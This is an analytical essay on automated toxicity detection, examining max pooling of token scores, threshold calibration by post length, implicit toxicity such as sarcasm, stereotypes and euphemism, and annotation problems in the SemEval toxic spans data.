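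Under these thresholds, "spineless", with a score of 0.62, would flag a 20-token post but not a 200-token one. A user whose short comment is flagged could reasonably ask why the same insult is allowed in a longer one. Anyone who noticed the rule could get a mild insult past the detector by adding harmless text, so the maximum would lose much of its protection against padding. Higher thresholds also don't prevent confident errors. The score for the "nt" in "magnificient" would exceed all three thresholds, and Xiang and colleagues' training method tends to produce extreme scores.

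It's safer to measure the thresholds than to calculate them from the formula, because the formula requires a value for p and an assumption about how errors cluster. For each length band, the platform collects posts that people have judged harmless, runs the detector on them and sets the threshold so that only 1% score above it. This accounts for any clustering of errors because it uses the scores of whole posts.

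Researchers have used this method to detect AI-generated text. *Reliably Bounding False Positives* (2025) describes separate thresholds for text-length intervals of equal width. Janga and Zhan tested the idea on three detectors at six lengths from 10 to 200 tokens, aiming for a false positive rate of 5%. Averaged over 300 random splits of the data, the rate was between 4.9% and 5.0% in every case. With a single threshold set at 200 tokens, the Binoculars detector wrongly flagged 29.4% of 10-token human-written passages.

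In that test, the detectors did worse on short texts because they average token scores, and an average over 10 tokens varies more than one over 200. With max pooling, a threshold set on short posts can produce false positives on long ones. Calibrating separately for each length band addresses both problems.

The length bands have to be fairly narrow. When Janga and Zhan used a single threshold for all passages from 10 to 100 tokens, Binoculars' false positive rate was 10.6% at the short end and 1.4% at the long end. Each band also needs enough data. In their method, a detector can't flag anything at a 1% rate unless the band has at least 99 calibration texts, and with so few texts the actual false positive rate varies considerably. Harmless posts of 1,000 tokens would have to come from outside the existing span datasets, and people would have to read them in full to confirm that they are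 harmless.

Even when the false positive rate is correct at each length, it can differ widely between topics. At 50 tokens, one of Janga and Zhan's thresholds gave a false positive rate of 13.2% on Wikipedia text and 0.8% on news, although the rate for all texts combined was close to 5%. A toxicity detector calibrated on a mix of gardening and crime stories could also have very different rates for the two topics.

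Calibration controls false alarms but doesn't make a detector better at finding its target. Binoculars caught 59% of AI-generated passages at 200 tokens but only 10.5% at 10 tokens. Janga and Zhan therefore let the system return no verdict at lengths where it would catch too few. With max pooling, long posts would be the concern, and a platform could send them to a moderator without a score.

### Scoring by sentence

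A post of 1,000 tokens may have only about 50 sentences. If a detector gives each sentence one score and the post gets the highest of them, the number of scores, n, falls from 1,000 to 50. If each sentence independently has a 0.1% chance of being wrongly flagged, the false positive rate for the post is 4.9%.

The gain depends on how the detector scores a sentence. If a sentence's score is the highest of its token scores, nothing changes, because the maximum of the sentence maxima is the maximum over all the tokens. With a p of 0.001, a 20-token sentence has an error rate of 2.0%, and a post of 50 such sentences again has an error rate of 63.2%. To be useful, the detector has to judge each sentence as a unit and have an error rate far below 2.0%. Keeping the post's rate at 1% would require an error rate of about 1 in 5,000 sentences.

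A detector that scores each sentence separately can't use the rest of the post to recognise a quotation. Its highlights are also less precise than those of a detector that scores each word, though a moderator may find a highlighted sentence easier to judge than a single word.

Gildenblat and colleagues tried to keep accidental high scores from determining the score of a whole bag of instances. Their method, certainty pooling, scores each instance several times with random parts of the network switched off. The bag then receives the score of the instance that best combines a high score with little variation between runs. In a test with bags of 100 handwritten digits, where a bag was positive if it contained a single 9, certainty pooling usually ranked bags more accurately than ordinary max pooling, especially with little training data.

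The method was tested on images, not on toxic posts, and its repeated runs would multiply the compute needed to score every post. It also filters out only errors the model is unsure about. If the model has firmly learned to treat "nt" as toxic, its score for "magnificient" may be just as high on every run.

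## Posts more toxic than any phrase in them: sarcasm, metaphor and implication

When max pooling clears a post, it relies on the upper-bound premise, that no post is more toxic than its most toxic span. Pavlopoulos, Laugier and colleagues give an example from Civil Comments that seems to break it. At least half of the original raters considered the post toxic, but it has no toxic span:

"So tired of all these Portlanders moving to California and ruining the culture."

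The writer then asks, "When will it stop?!?" "Tired" and "ruining" are negative words, but they also appear in harmless complaints, such as those about rain. The insult comes from joining "all these Portlanders" to "ruining the culture", which blames everyone from one city for the damage. Replacing "Portlanders" with "developers" would make the sentence a complaint about an industry, while replacing it with the name of an ethnic minority would make it much worse. No phrase much shorter than the sentence contains the whole accusation.

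The missing span is weaker evidence than it looks, because a span needed a majority of raters. If three raters each marked a different phrase, the post would also have no span. Some of this post's raters may not have found it toxic at all. Still, no phrase in the post seems as hostile as the whole.

### Two ways of sorting implicit toxicity

Toxicity like this is implicit, meaning that it comes from what the post implies and not from any phrase that is toxic in itself. *Understanding Abuse* (Waseem, Davidson and colleagues, 2017) compares the difference between explicit and implicit abuse to the difference between a word's literal meaning and its associations. Two later papers divide implicit abuse into types.

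In *Implicitly Abusive Language* (2021), Wiegand, Ruppenhofer and Eder took 500 posts from each of five English datasets. Every post was labelled abusive but contained no word from a lexicon of abusive words. In *Latent Hatred* (2021), ElSherief, Ziems and colleagues collected tweets from the accounts of American hate groups and filtered out those with slurs or swear words. Three trained annotators then sorted 4,153 implicitly hateful tweets into categories. The table matches the two papers' categories by meaning, but the match is only rough.

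| Form | Wiegand and colleagues | ElSherief and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Stereotypes | Stereotype 12.4%, group as perpetrators 15.0% | Stereotypes and misinformation 24.8% |
| Comparison and metaphor | Comparison 0.4%, dehumanization 1.9% | Inferiority 5.8% |
| Sarcasm and humour | Sarcasm 0.4%, jokes 8.7% | Irony 3.2% |
| Euphemism | 1.8% | No category |
| Threats and calls for harm | Call for action 2.8% | Threats and intimidation 1.4% |
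| Rhetorical questions | 1.4% | No category |
| Casting the majority as the victim | No category | White grievance 35.0% |
| Praising hate groups or the in-group's power | No category | Incitement 28.3% |
| Everything else | Other 16.8%, unclear 23.9%, explicit after all 14.5% | Other 1.4% |

Xiang and colleagues mention sarcasm and metaphor as exceptions to their assumption, but both are rare in these collections. Stereotypes are far more common, and the Portlanders post is closer to a stereotype than to sarcasm. But neither collection resembles an ordinary comment section. Nearly all of the jokes come from one dataset that took posts from joke forums, and one would expect hate groups to write about grievance and incitement. The categories are also hard to apply. When ElSherief and colleagues tried the task on crowd workers, agreement was below 30%, so they trained their own annotators.

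### How harmless words add up to an insult

Sarcasm usually presents an insult as praise. *Sledgehammer or Scalpel?* (Wang, Tao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example "Look at how 'brave' she is for wearing that." The insult depends mostly on "brave", which is a positive word. Clothes take courage only if most people would be embarrassed to wear them, so the reader concludes that the praise is insincere and the outfit is ugly. The same opening is sincere in "Look at how brave she is for going in there", said of a firefighter.

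A detector can't treat signs of sarcasm as toxic in themselves. For *SarcasTraps* (Metin and Keküllüoğlu, 2026), a collection of 479 Turkish forum entries, annotators first worked out what a sarcastic writer meant and then judged whether that was hateful. They found 94 entries that were sarcastic and hateful, and 107 that were sarcastic but not hateful. One of the latter answers the question of whether Freemasons or Jews rule the world by saying that minibus and taxi drivers do.

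A comparison can insult someone without using a toxic word. *Implicitly Abusive Comparisons* (Wiegand, Geulig and Ruppenhofer, 2021) gives the example "You look like the back end of a bus". "You look like" could also introduce "a princess" or "your brother", and "back end" and "bus" would be harmless in a traffic report. The reader applies whatever is unattractive about the back of a bus to the person. Another of the paper's examples is "Your hair looks like you have been electrocuted". A detector might flag "electrocuted" because it is a violent word, but the insult is about untidy hair.

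A metaphor can leave a better clue. Wiegand, Ruppenhofer and Eder describe posts in which people "waddle" or "mushroom", verbs normally used for ducks and fungi. A score that takes context into account could be high for "waddle" when the subject is a group of people and low when it is a duck. A moderator who saw the verb highlighted would probably understand why.

Euphemism replaces a harsh statement with a weak one. Wiegand, Ruppenhofer and Eder translate "I'm not excited about your existence" as "I hate you." Taken literally, the sentence reports a lack of enthusiasm. "Excited" is positive, "not" just reverses it, and "existence" is neutral. The sentence is hostile because the writer is unenthusiastic about the other person being alive.

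Coded terms look similar but pose a different problem for max pooling. In a harmless example from *"Newspaper Eat" Means "Not Tasty"* (2026), Chinese reviewers write "newspaper eat" to say that food tastes bad. Waseem and colleagues describe users who wrote "skype" and "Google" in place of slurs. For anyone who knows the code, such a post contains a toxic span, often a single word, so the upper-bound premise holds. The detector misses the post because it has learned only the word's ordinary meaning, and new training examples could correct that without changing the pooling rule.

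A post can imply a stereotype without stating it. *Towards a comprehensive taxonomy of online abusive language informed by machine leaning* (2025) gives the example "Someone of your background must find this task challenging". "Someone of your background" puts the listener in a group without naming it, and "must" implies that the difficulty follows from belonging to that group. The reader has to infer the insult, which is that people with that background are less capable. "Find this task challenging" could be sympathetic, and the whole sentence becomes kind if "of your background" is changed to "with your workload".

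Stereotypes can even sound like praise, so Wiegand, Ruppenhofer and Eder warn that a filter for negative statements would miss many of them. They expect posts that accuse a whole group of crimes to be easier to detect, because a verb such as "steal" names the offence. In other posts, the hostility comes from an implied relation between two clauses. ElSherief and colleagues quote "I like him and he's white", where "and" suggests "because". They found relations of this kind in 19 of 100 hateful tweets that their best classifier had missed.

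Threats can be phrased as plain facts, as in the invented example "I know where you park your car." Any neighbour might know this, but a stranger in an argument has no ordinary reason to mention it, so the reader imagines what the stranger might do there. From a colleague who wants to return an umbrella, the same sentence is helpful. Calls for harm often contain more evidence in their wording. In "He should be given 5000 volts!", "should" and "volts" together suggest a demand for electrocution, and Wiegand, Ruppenhofer and Eder think a classifier could learn to recognise that combination.

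Many of these insults can be located in a clause but not in a single word. Wiegand, Ruppenhofer and Eder recommend labelling abusive clauses, partly because people often quote a stereotype to reject it. If spans were clauses, the premise that a post is no more toxic than its most toxic span would hold for most stereotypes and euphemisms. It would still fail for "I like him and he's white", and a detector that scores single tokens would still need one token to represent the whole clause.

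### Slights that accumulate

Several mild insults can also add up to a toxic post. In the invented reply "Cute theory. Did you finish school? Maybe let the adults talk.", readers might rate each sentence 0.4 for toxicity on its own but the whole reply 0.7. With a threshold of 0.5, max pooling would not flag the reply if each token's score reflected only the sentence containing it.

The slights together are more insulting than the sum of each one alone, because each affects how people read the next. "Cute theory" might be affectionate by itself, but nobody would read it that way after "Did you finish school?" A contextual model could therefore score "adults" higher here than in a post containing only the last sentence. But if every slight keeps its score of 0.4, the maximum is still 0.4.

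Pavlopoulos and colleagues' overview of the SemEval task includes a possible real example of a post more toxic than any phrase in it. In a long post labelled as having no toxic span, the writer calls the people who signed a letter "anti-American" and refers to their "twisted PC nonsense". The example is ambiguous because the post also mentions "stupid people", an ordinary insult that the annotators could have marked.

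Toxicity can also accumulate over many posts. Waseem and colleagues note that definitions of cyberbullying usually include repetition. A message such as "Nice shoes again" may be harmless at first but become cruel by the thirtieth time it is sent. No pooling function applied to one message at a time can detect this.

### Posts that depend on their target or on the message they answer

Xiang and colleagues report that their joint BERT model missed the toxic post "Degenerate comment." They attribute the error to missing context, such as the target of the remark. This is reasonable, since "degenerate" has neutral uses, for example in mathematics, and only the thread shows whose comment the writer means. But if readers take the word as an insult, the post contains a one-word toxic span. The upper-bound premise then holds, and the model's mistake was scoring "Degenerate" too low.

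Missing context explains even less of another of their examples, in which the writer suspects that "the left lacks the mental capacity to reason", because the target is in the sentence. This example is difficult because "lacks the mental capacity" could come from a medical report and the insult is spread over several words.

Some replies are a clearer problem for the premise because their meaning depends on the post they answer. In *Toxicity Detection*, Pavlopoulos, Sorensen and colleagues (2020) give the example of "nope, I don't think so" in reply to "might it be that I am sincere?" The reply accuses the other person of lying, but none of its words convey that without the question.

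To see how often this happens, they showed 250 Wikipedia comments to two separate groups of raters. One group also saw the previous comment and the title of the discussion. With that context, nine comments' labels changed from non-toxic to toxic and four changed the other way. Each group gave only three ratings per comment, so ordinary disagreement among raters may account for some of the 13 changes.

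A larger study found that context makes a post seem less toxic more often than it makes it seem more toxic. In *Toxicity Detection can be Sensitive to the Conversational Context* (2021), Xenos, Pavlopoulos and colleagues had new raters judge 10,000 posts from Civil Comments with the previous post visible. The share of raters who called a post toxic fell for 24.3% of the posts and rose for 9.6%. One of the largest increases was for "oh Chuckie you are such a tattle tale", which went from 36.6% to 80% when raters could see that it was a reply to "Oh Don you are soooo predictable." The original ratings came from other people at another time, so these changes reflect both the added context and the change of raters. The label of toxic or non-toxic stayed the same for 94.7% of the posts. Replies that are toxic only in context seem to be uncommon in these two sources.

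A developer can give BERT the previous message along with the reply, but max pooling must then cover only the reply's tokens. Otherwise a polite answer to "You're an idiot" would get the insult's score.

*Toxicity Is a Property of Communicative Events* (2025) objects to the idea that a text has a fixed toxicity that context only helps reveal. If the paper is right, neither premise is true or false until we specify who is reading the post and in what conversation. Both premises can still be tested against the judgments of a particular group of raters, and Civil Comments provides only such judgments.

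### What one token can carry

A max-pooling detector can still flag an implicitly toxic post, because any token's score can reflect the whole text, as in Bujel and colleagues' experiment, where even a comma scored 0.99. If the last word of "Look at how 'brave' she is for wearing that" gets a contextual score of 0.9, the detector correctly flags the post.

The highlight is then on "that", which doesn't help a moderator. A highlight on "brave" would be somewhat better because it might prompt the moderator to notice the sarcasm, but a hurried one could just as easily take it for an error. For implicit toxicity, the word that sets the score may only be where the model stores its judgment of the whole post.

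An experiment by Pavlopoulos, Laugier and colleagues suggests that classifying a post as toxic and finding the toxic spans in it are separate abilities. They trained two classifiers on whole posts and used the attention weights to find toxic spans. BERT was the better classifier, ranking a random toxic post above a random harmless one 96.1% of the time, compared with 90.9% for an older recurrent network. But BERT's weights were worse at finding the spans, with an F1 of 49.1 against 57.7. Neither classifier used max pooling, so the result only shows that a more accurate classifier isn't necessarily better at finding toxic spans.

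A sentence would explain these posts better than a highlighted word. ElSherief and colleagues had two annotators write down whom each hateful tweet targeted and what it implied, in a fixed form such as "[group] are [description]". For the Portlanders post, the statement might be "Portlanders ruin the places they move to." They also trained GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, to write such statements, and considered the results promising. Max pooling can't produce such a statement because it can only select a word already in the post.

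### When the two training errors conflict

Toxic posts without a toxic span also cause a problem in training, because they make the two equally weighted errors in Xiang and colleagues' joint loss conflict. The Portlanders post is labelled 1, so the post error pushes its highest token score towards 1. Its tokens are all labelled 0, so the span error pushes every score towards 0, and no set of scores can make both errors zero.

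We can calculate the compromise. Ignore punctuation, treat each of the post's 17 words as one token, and suppose that one word scores m while the rest score 0. The loss is

loss = 0.5 × (m − 1)² + 0.5 × m² / 17

which is lowest at m = 17/18, or about 0.94. For a post of n tokens the best value is n/(n + 1), so the post error nearly wins, and it wins more clearly in longer posts. This assumes that the span error is an average over tokens, as the name "mean squared error" suggests. If it were a sum, the best value would be 0.5 at every length, exactly on the usual threshold.

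The loss is the same whether "ruining", "Portlanders" or "the" gets the 0.94. During training, the post error raises the score of whichever word already scores highest, which is likely to be a negative word or the name of a group.

The more worrying possibility is that a max-pooling detector learns to put the toxicity of stereotypes on group names. It would then also flag harmless posts about those groups, so training posts that break the upper-bound premise would cause false positives, the kind of error normally associated with the lower-bound premise. In one dataset that Wiegand, Ruppenhofer and Eder examined, 93.8% of the posts that mentioned Jews were abusive, so a classifier could do well there by reacting to the name alone. Palliser Sans and Rial Farràs (2021), in *HLE-UPC at SemEval-2021 Task 5*, found that their span detector marked "immigrants" as toxic next to "Mexican" but not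 next to "American".

The zero labels also represent the annotators' judgments poorly. Annotators highlighted nothing when the whole comment deserved marking, so a comment with no marked span may be toxic throughout. A missing span can also result from disagreement among annotators. The SemEval data contains the post "Fits the despicable piece of trash like a glove" with no toxic span, and a model trained on that label would learn that "despicable" and "trash" are harmless there.

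A developer could avoid the conflict by leaving posts without a marked span out of the span error. Pavlopoulos, Laugier and colleagues' data also records when a rater ticked the box marking a comment as toxic as a whole, so the developer could treat those posts separately. The post error would still depend on one word's score, with no label to show which word it should be.

### Are these posts hard for every model?

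Xiang and colleagues respond that sarcastic and metaphorical posts are difficult for any model to identify. This is a fair defence of their detector, but it doesn't support the upper-bound premise, which is about how toxic a post is compared with its phrases. Readers who object to the Portlanders post do so whether or not a model can detect it.

Wiegand, Ruppenhofer and Eder expected that, with suitable training data, detectors could learn to recognise many accusations against groups, abusive comparisons, euphemisms and calls for harm. They were pessimistic mainly about jokes, sarcasm, rhetorical questions and other posts that take knowledge of the world to understand.

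Recent models still struggle with such posts, but they fail in different ways. In *ParsHate* (2026), a study of Persian posts, a fine-tuned Llama 3 model scored an F1 of 84 on explicit hate and between 2 and 5 on the implicit kinds. In Metin and Keküllüoğlu's tests, fine-tuned detectors missed more hate when it was sarcastic. General-purpose language models found more of it but wrongly flagged more sarcastic posts that weren't hateful. The annotators also found sarcasm hard to judge, agreeing less about whether an entry was sarcastic than about whether it was hateful.

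Xiang and colleagues would need to show that their whole-post classifiers miss the same posts before they could attribute the misses to the posts rather than the pooling rule. The published figures are not enough to show this, because the whole-post classifiers had much higher false positive rates. A fair test would set both kinds of detector to the same false positive rate and compare them on toxic posts without a toxic span.

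## How often no toxic span can be marked, and how detectors do on implicit toxicity

A toxic post with no toxic span contradicts the premise that no post is more toxic than its most toxic span. Published figures for the share of toxic posts in Civil Comments that lack such a span range from 5% to 45%. Most of that range comes from differences in how researchers collected and combined the annotations, so the figures can't be used as evidence about implicit toxicity without accounting for those differences.

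### The raters and their instructions

For the SemEval task, Pavlopoulos and colleagues used about 30,000 comments already rated toxic and recruited new raters on Appen, a crowdsourcing platform, to highlight the words that made them toxic. The raters also assigned each highlighted passage to one of five categories, such as insult or threat. These categories were mainly meant to get raters thinking about the task, and the researchers merged them afterwards. A rater who highlighted nothing had to tick a box saying either that the comment wasn't toxic or that the whole comment should be marked.

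Each post was meant to have seven raters, but some had only two. Pavlopoulos and colleagues measured agreement between raters with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for agreement no better than chance and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.61 on a first batch of 35 posts and stayed above 0.55 on later samples of up to 1,000.

People had judged the posts in the task clearly toxic. Paraschiv, Cercel and Dascalu (2021), in *UPB at SemEval-2021 Task 5*, looked up the original labels and found that they averaged 0.84. Only 17 of the 2,000 test posts had a label below 0.75, so the task data, like the test posts that Xiang and colleagues chose, may contain few veiled insults.

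### From 528 posts to 5,000

| Data | Posts | Posts without a span | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| SemEval, trial set | 690 | 43 | 6.2% |
| SemEval, training set | 7,939 | 485 | 6.1% |
| SemEval, test set | 2,000 | about 394 | 19.7% |
| 2022 release | 11,035 | about 5,000 | about 45% |

The counts for the trial and training sets come from Ranasinghe, Sarkar and colleagues (2021), in *WLV-RIT at SemEval-2021 Task 5*. Across both sets, 528 of 8,629 posts (6.1%) have no marked span. Xiang and colleagues also report 528, but out of 10,000. They probably combined the count from the trial and training sets with a rounded total for the whole task, since the organisers published the test labels only after the competition. With the test set included, about 922 of 10,629 posts (8.7%) have no marked span.

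The share of posts with no toxic span marked is three times as high in the test set as in the training set, although the original raters considered the two sets almost equally toxic. Paraschiv and colleagues give average labels of 0.844 and 0.843. The test posts are slightly shorter, and each had at least three raters, while some training posts had two. It isn't clear that either difference is large enough to explain the gap.

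The jump to 5,000 is even stranger because the posts are nearly the same. The SemEval data is part of the set that Pavlopoulos, Laugier and colleagues released in 2022, which has only about 400 more posts. Even if none of those 400 has a span, about 3,700 posts must have lost their spans between the SemEval version and the release. The total number of spans fell from roughly 13,900 to 6,400. The longest spans also disappeared. *UTNLP at SemEval-2021 Task 5* (Salemi, Sabri and colleagues, 2021) mentions a span of 176 words in the SemEval data, while the longest in the release has 87 characters.

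Pavlopoulos, Laugier and colleagues attribute the high number partly to their majority rule, which required at least two of a post's three raters to highlight the same character. But the SemEval data also used a majority rule, so the rule alone can't account for the change. The difference may lie in which raters the majority included. Suppose one rater highlights "jerk" and the other two tick the box for "not toxic". The word is dropped if all three raters count, because it has one vote in three, but it stays if only raters who highlighted something count, because it then has one vote in one. If the researchers switched from counting only those raters to counting all of them, thousands of spans would disappear. This is a guess, and the two papers also differ in the number of raters per post.

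### What a missing span can mean

Xiang and colleagues write that annotators left the 528 posts unmarked because they considered each post toxic as a whole. This explanation is possible, and it is the one that matters for the upper-bound premise, but there are at least three others.

A post may have no span because the new raters didn't find it toxic. When five people re-rated 87 posts from the release, the majority judged 36 of them (41%) not toxic. Such posts will almost certainly have no span, because most of their raters highlight nothing. If the same share holds for the whole release, this explains about 4,600 of the roughly 5,000 posts without a span. The sample is small, and the true number could plausibly be between 3,400 and 5,700, but it's quite possible that only a few hundred posts in the release are toxic to most raters and have no span.

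Raters can also agree that a post is toxic but disagree about which words make it so. Suppose each of three raters independently has a 40% chance of highlighting a particular insult. At least one highlights it 78% of the time, but two or more do so only 35% of the time, so most posts of this kind would have no span. Raters agreed more about the words when they agreed that the post was toxic. Kappa was 0.48 on all 87 re-rated posts, 0.55 on the 51 that a majority found toxic, and 0.65 on the 31 that all five found toxic.

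Finally, some labels are mistakes. The training post "So is his mother. They are silver spoon parasites." has no span, although "parasites" is an obvious candidate. One test post without a span calls the person it addresses "dumb ass" and somebody else a clown. Salemi and colleagues found a comment about liars and thugs in which the only marked text was "r one th", a fragment of "for one thing". *NLRG at SemEval-2021 Task 5* (2021) describes a post in which "ignorant" is unmarked, though annotators marked that word 270 times elsewhere, by Xiang and colleagues' count.

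Counting posts without a marked span can also miss posts that violate the premise. In the post about wanting to "overthrow this jerk", the word "jerk" is marked, but many readers would find the call to arms worse than the insult.

For these reasons, the posts without a span are a poor test set for implicit toxicity. A better one would be the posts in the release for which at least two of the three raters ticked the box for the whole comment, because those raters found the post toxic but couldn't, or wouldn't, attribute the toxicity to a particular phrase. Some of these posts would be strings of open insults, which are easy to remove by hand.

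### Why systems marked something anyway

According to Pavlopoulos and colleagues, many teams in the SemEval task reported extremely poor results on posts without a toxic span, because their systems tended to mark something in every post.

When annotators marked nothing in a post, the scoring rule gives a system 1 point if it also marks nothing and 0 otherwise. The system can't earn partial credit because there is no annotated span to overlap with, so it scores 0 whether it highlights a single letter or the whole post.

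Paraschiv and colleagues' system marked a span in 295 of the roughly 394 test posts that had none, so it was right on about a quarter of them. Its overall score was 65.7 out of 100, which implies an average of about 76 on the posts that did have a span. If it had left all 394 unmarked and scored the same on the rest, its overall score would have been about 80, above the winning team's 70.8.

Marking something was still reasonable. If p is the probability that a post has no span, leaving it unmarked scores p on average. Marking it scores (1 − p) × 0.76, where 0.76 is the system's average on posts with a span, so marking scores higher unless p is above 0.43. Only 6% of the training posts lacked a span, so a system needed strong evidence from the post itself to justify leaving it unmarked, and the labels provided little consistent evidence to learn from.

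Some of the spans that models marked and that scored zero were probably correct. In an error analysis, *You Only Prompt Once* (2023) reports that a language model sometimes found toxic spans that the human annotators had missed. In Pavlopoulos, Laugier and colleagues' tests, the best model scored zero for marking a span in a post about a cabinet that is "still a cabal of losers", because the labels contain no span for that post.

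Under this rule, a system that never marks anything would score about 45 on the 2022 release, because about 45% of the posts lack a span. The plain look-up of toxic words scored lower, at 41.0, and the method that used BERT's attention weights scored only slightly higher, at 49.1. On the SemEval test set, where marking nothing scores 19.7, a carefully built word list reached 65.0, within six points of the winner. Most of the toxicity that annotators marked there must therefore be quite explicit.

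To avoid marking everything, Salemi and colleagues trained a whole-post classifier and highlighted words only if it judged the post hateful. This scored 0.609 in the competition, and the score rose to 0.808 when they replaced the classifier's decisions with the true ones. Every post in the task had already been called toxic, so the true decisions presumably record whether the annotators marked a span. The gain is almost exactly the share of test posts without a span, as we'd expect if the classifier had judged nearly all of those posts hateful and both scores come from the test set. The method also handled longer spans poorly, which matters for implicit toxicity. It found 78% of single-word spans but only 16% of longer ones in full, because the attention weights concentrated on one word.

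*Cross-Domain Toxic Spans Detection* (2023) also puts a whole-post classifier in front of the span detector. It adds non-toxic posts to the test and averages the scores for toxic and non-toxic posts separately, so the result doesn't depend on how many of each a dataset contains.

Such a two-stage system can, in principle, flag a post without highlighting any words. A max-pooling detector that uses one threshold for words and posts can't, because a post's score is the score of its most toxic word. The correct output for the post about Portlanders would be a flag with no marked words, so this detector would either miss the post or wrongly mark at least one word in it.

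### Sarcastic hate in Turkish

Newer tests of implicit toxicity mostly avoid these problems by labelling whole posts. *SarcasTraps*, published in October 2026, lets us compare sarcastic hate with plain hate about the same groups.

Metin and Keküllüoğlu took their 479 entries from Ekşi Sözlük, a Turkish site where users write short entries under a shared title. They searched for titles about Greeks, Jews and Israelis, and immigrants, and picked those where hostility seemed likely. The collection has 154 hateful and 124 harmless entries without sarcasm, in addition to the 94 hateful and 107 harmless sarcastic ones.

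They fine-tuned two BERT-type models, BERTurk and XLM-RoBERTa, on each of two older Turkish datasets, called SU-HS and Mayda here, and repeated each training run five times. They also gave OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and Meta's Llama-3.3-70B a definition of hate speech and asked for a yes-or-no answer, without giving any examples. All models saw both the title and the entry. The percentages below are calculated from the paper's accuracy, precision and recall.

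| Model | Hate missed, plain | Hate missed, sarcastic | Harmless flagged, plain | Harmless flagged, sarcastic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERTurk (SU-HS) | 21% | 63% | 15% | 14% |
| BERTurk (Mayda) | 18% | 60% | 20% | 23% |
| XLM-RoBERTa (SU-HS) | 33% | 71% | 9% | 9% |
| XLM-RoBERTa (Mayda) | 35% | 68% | 14% | 27% |
| GPT-4.1 | 1% | 18% | 26% | 55% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 2% | 24% | 42% | 60% |

The fine-tuned models missed well over half of the sarcastic hate. All four versions missed the same 41 of the 94 entries, many of which used mock praise or an implied threat. The large language models missed far fewer entries but flagged more than half of the harmless sarcasm, including political criticism.

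Excessive strictness alone doesn't seem to explain the large models' errors on sarcasm, because they also have trouble telling hateful sarcastic entries from harmless ones. We can measure how well a model separates the two classes by subtracting the share of harmless entries it flags from the share of hateful ones it flags. For GPT-4.1 this gap is 73 percentage points on plain entries and 27 on sarcastic ones. For BERTurk trained on SU-HS, it's 64 and 23. GPT-4.1 therefore has only a small advantage on sarcasm, and most of the visible difference between the two models comes from how readily they flag anything. Flagging every sarcastic entry would give an F1 of 0.64, and the two large language models got 0.67 and 0.62.

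One of the hateful entries appears under a title that refers to an "invasion" of a beach by Syrians. The entry calls them brothers and asks whether people who are tired of war shouldn't enjoy the beach a little. Nothing in the entry itself is hostile. A token-level detector could give "invasion" a high score, but any sincere entries by other users appear under the same title, and the detector would need to use context to keep the word's score low for those.

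The collection is small, and it has a far higher proportion of hate than the site as a whole because of how Metin and Keküllüoğlu chose titles. Both language models were at least a year old when the study came out, so newer ones may do better.

### Sending each post to a different method

*Sledgehammer or Scalpel?* (Wang, Tao and colleagues, August 2026) tests FAID, a system that uses a small BERT model to sort posts into three kinds and handles each kind differently. If the meaning seems explicit, another lightly trained BERT model classifies the post. If the post hints at a particular person, group or event, a large language model writes an explanation, and a BERT model then reads the post and the explanation together. If the post depends on missing context, the language model classifies it by following a list of written rules that several AI agents revised during training. The language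 model is GPT-4 for English and DeepSeek-V3 for Chinese.

The table gives accuracy in percent on two English datasets, SBIC and LHd (the *Latent Hatred* tweets), and two Chinese ones. HateBERT and AmpleHate are BERT-type classifiers, and DuPL has a language model generate arguments about possible hateful readings before classifying the post.

| Method | SBIC | LHd | State_ToxiCN | ProsCons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
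| HateBERT | 68.1 | 62.9 | 56.6 | 68.3 |
| AmpleHate | 74.7 | 66.7 | 73.6 | 89.2 |
| GPT-4 | 75.4 | 64.5 | 71.9 | 82.9 |
| DuPL | 79.6 | 66.9 | 74.0 | 80.4 |
| FAID | 82.3 | 69.6 | 74.7 | 91.3 |

FAID has the highest accuracy on all four datasets, but some of the margins are small. On State_ToxiCN it leads DuPL by 0.7 points, and FAID's results varied by several points between runs. AmpleHate also has a clearly better F1 on that dataset. On LHd, even the best system misclassifies about three in ten posts.

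Wang, Tao and colleagues also swapped the methods around, and those results are more interesting for max pooling. On posts that hint at a target, using the small BERT model alone lowered accuracy from 84.5% to 66.6% on SBIC and from 81.2% to 60.4% on LHd. On posts that depend on missing context, accuracy fell from 80.9% to 66.2% on SBIC and from 68.1% to 60.4% on LHd. This BERT model had seen only a handful of labelled examples, so the figures understate what BERT could learn. But HateBERT, trained on 800 posts, reached only 62.9% on LHd.

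These classifiers judge the post as a whole and still do badly, which gives some support to Xiang and colleagues' view that implicit posts are hard for any model, or at least for any model of BERT's size. A max-pooling detector built on BERT would have the same limited knowledge of the world, apart from any difficulty that max pooling adds. Neither this study nor *SarcasTraps* includes a max-pooling detector, so their results don't show how large that added difficulty is.

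The language model also did better than BERT on most of the surface-level posts. Sending those posts to it raised accuracy from 81.6% to 88.8% on SBIC and from 63.7% to 71.0% on LHd, but lowered accuracy on ProsCons. Wang, Tao and colleagues keep the small model for these posts because it takes about 0.04 seconds per post, while the language model takes seconds or tens of seconds. That difference may decide which model a site with millions of comments a day uses.

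Wang, Tao and colleagues also print a few cases of metaphor and euphemism. FAID detected the toxicity in a Chinese comment that praises someone's skilful movements as those of a cotton picker. It missed "I'm sure you'll enjoy the new camp facilities" and a remark that a quickly promoted woman must know how to communicate with male bosses. They attribute both misses to misleading positive words such as "enjoy". Most token-level detectors would give these words low scores. A few hand-picked cases can't give an error rate for metaphor or euphemism.

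### ToxiGen and harmless statements about minorities

ToxiGen is a collection of about 274,000 machine-written statements about 13 minority groups. It contains both toxic and benign statements, according to *When to Invoke* (2026). The toxic ones mostly express stereotypes in polite, grammatical sentences, without slurs or swearing.

Surana, Rathod and Kurra Satishkumar (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Toxicity in Large Language Models*, used ToxiGen to test DExperts, a method for making a language model's writing less toxic. DExperts adjusts GPT-2's word probabilities using two extra models, one trained on toxic comments and one on non-toxic comments. Words become more probable if the non-toxic model rates them likely, and less probable if the toxic model does. A continuation counted as safe if Perspective API scored it below 0.5. By this measure, 100% of continuations were safe with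 prompts from ordinary web pages, and 98.5% with prompts from ToxiGen.

Surana and colleagues take the drop as a sign that the method is weaker against implicit hate, but the evidence for this is thin. The continuations of ToxiGen prompts could be up to 50% longer, and without results for plain GPT-2 on the same prompts, we can't separate the effect of the prompts from a weakness in the method. The bigger problem is that Perspective, which scored the texts, is unreliable on implicit toxicity, as they acknowledge, so it could easily score a politely worded stereotype as safe. The true share of safe texts may be well below 98.5%, and the figure doesn't measure how well any detector recognises implicit toxicity.

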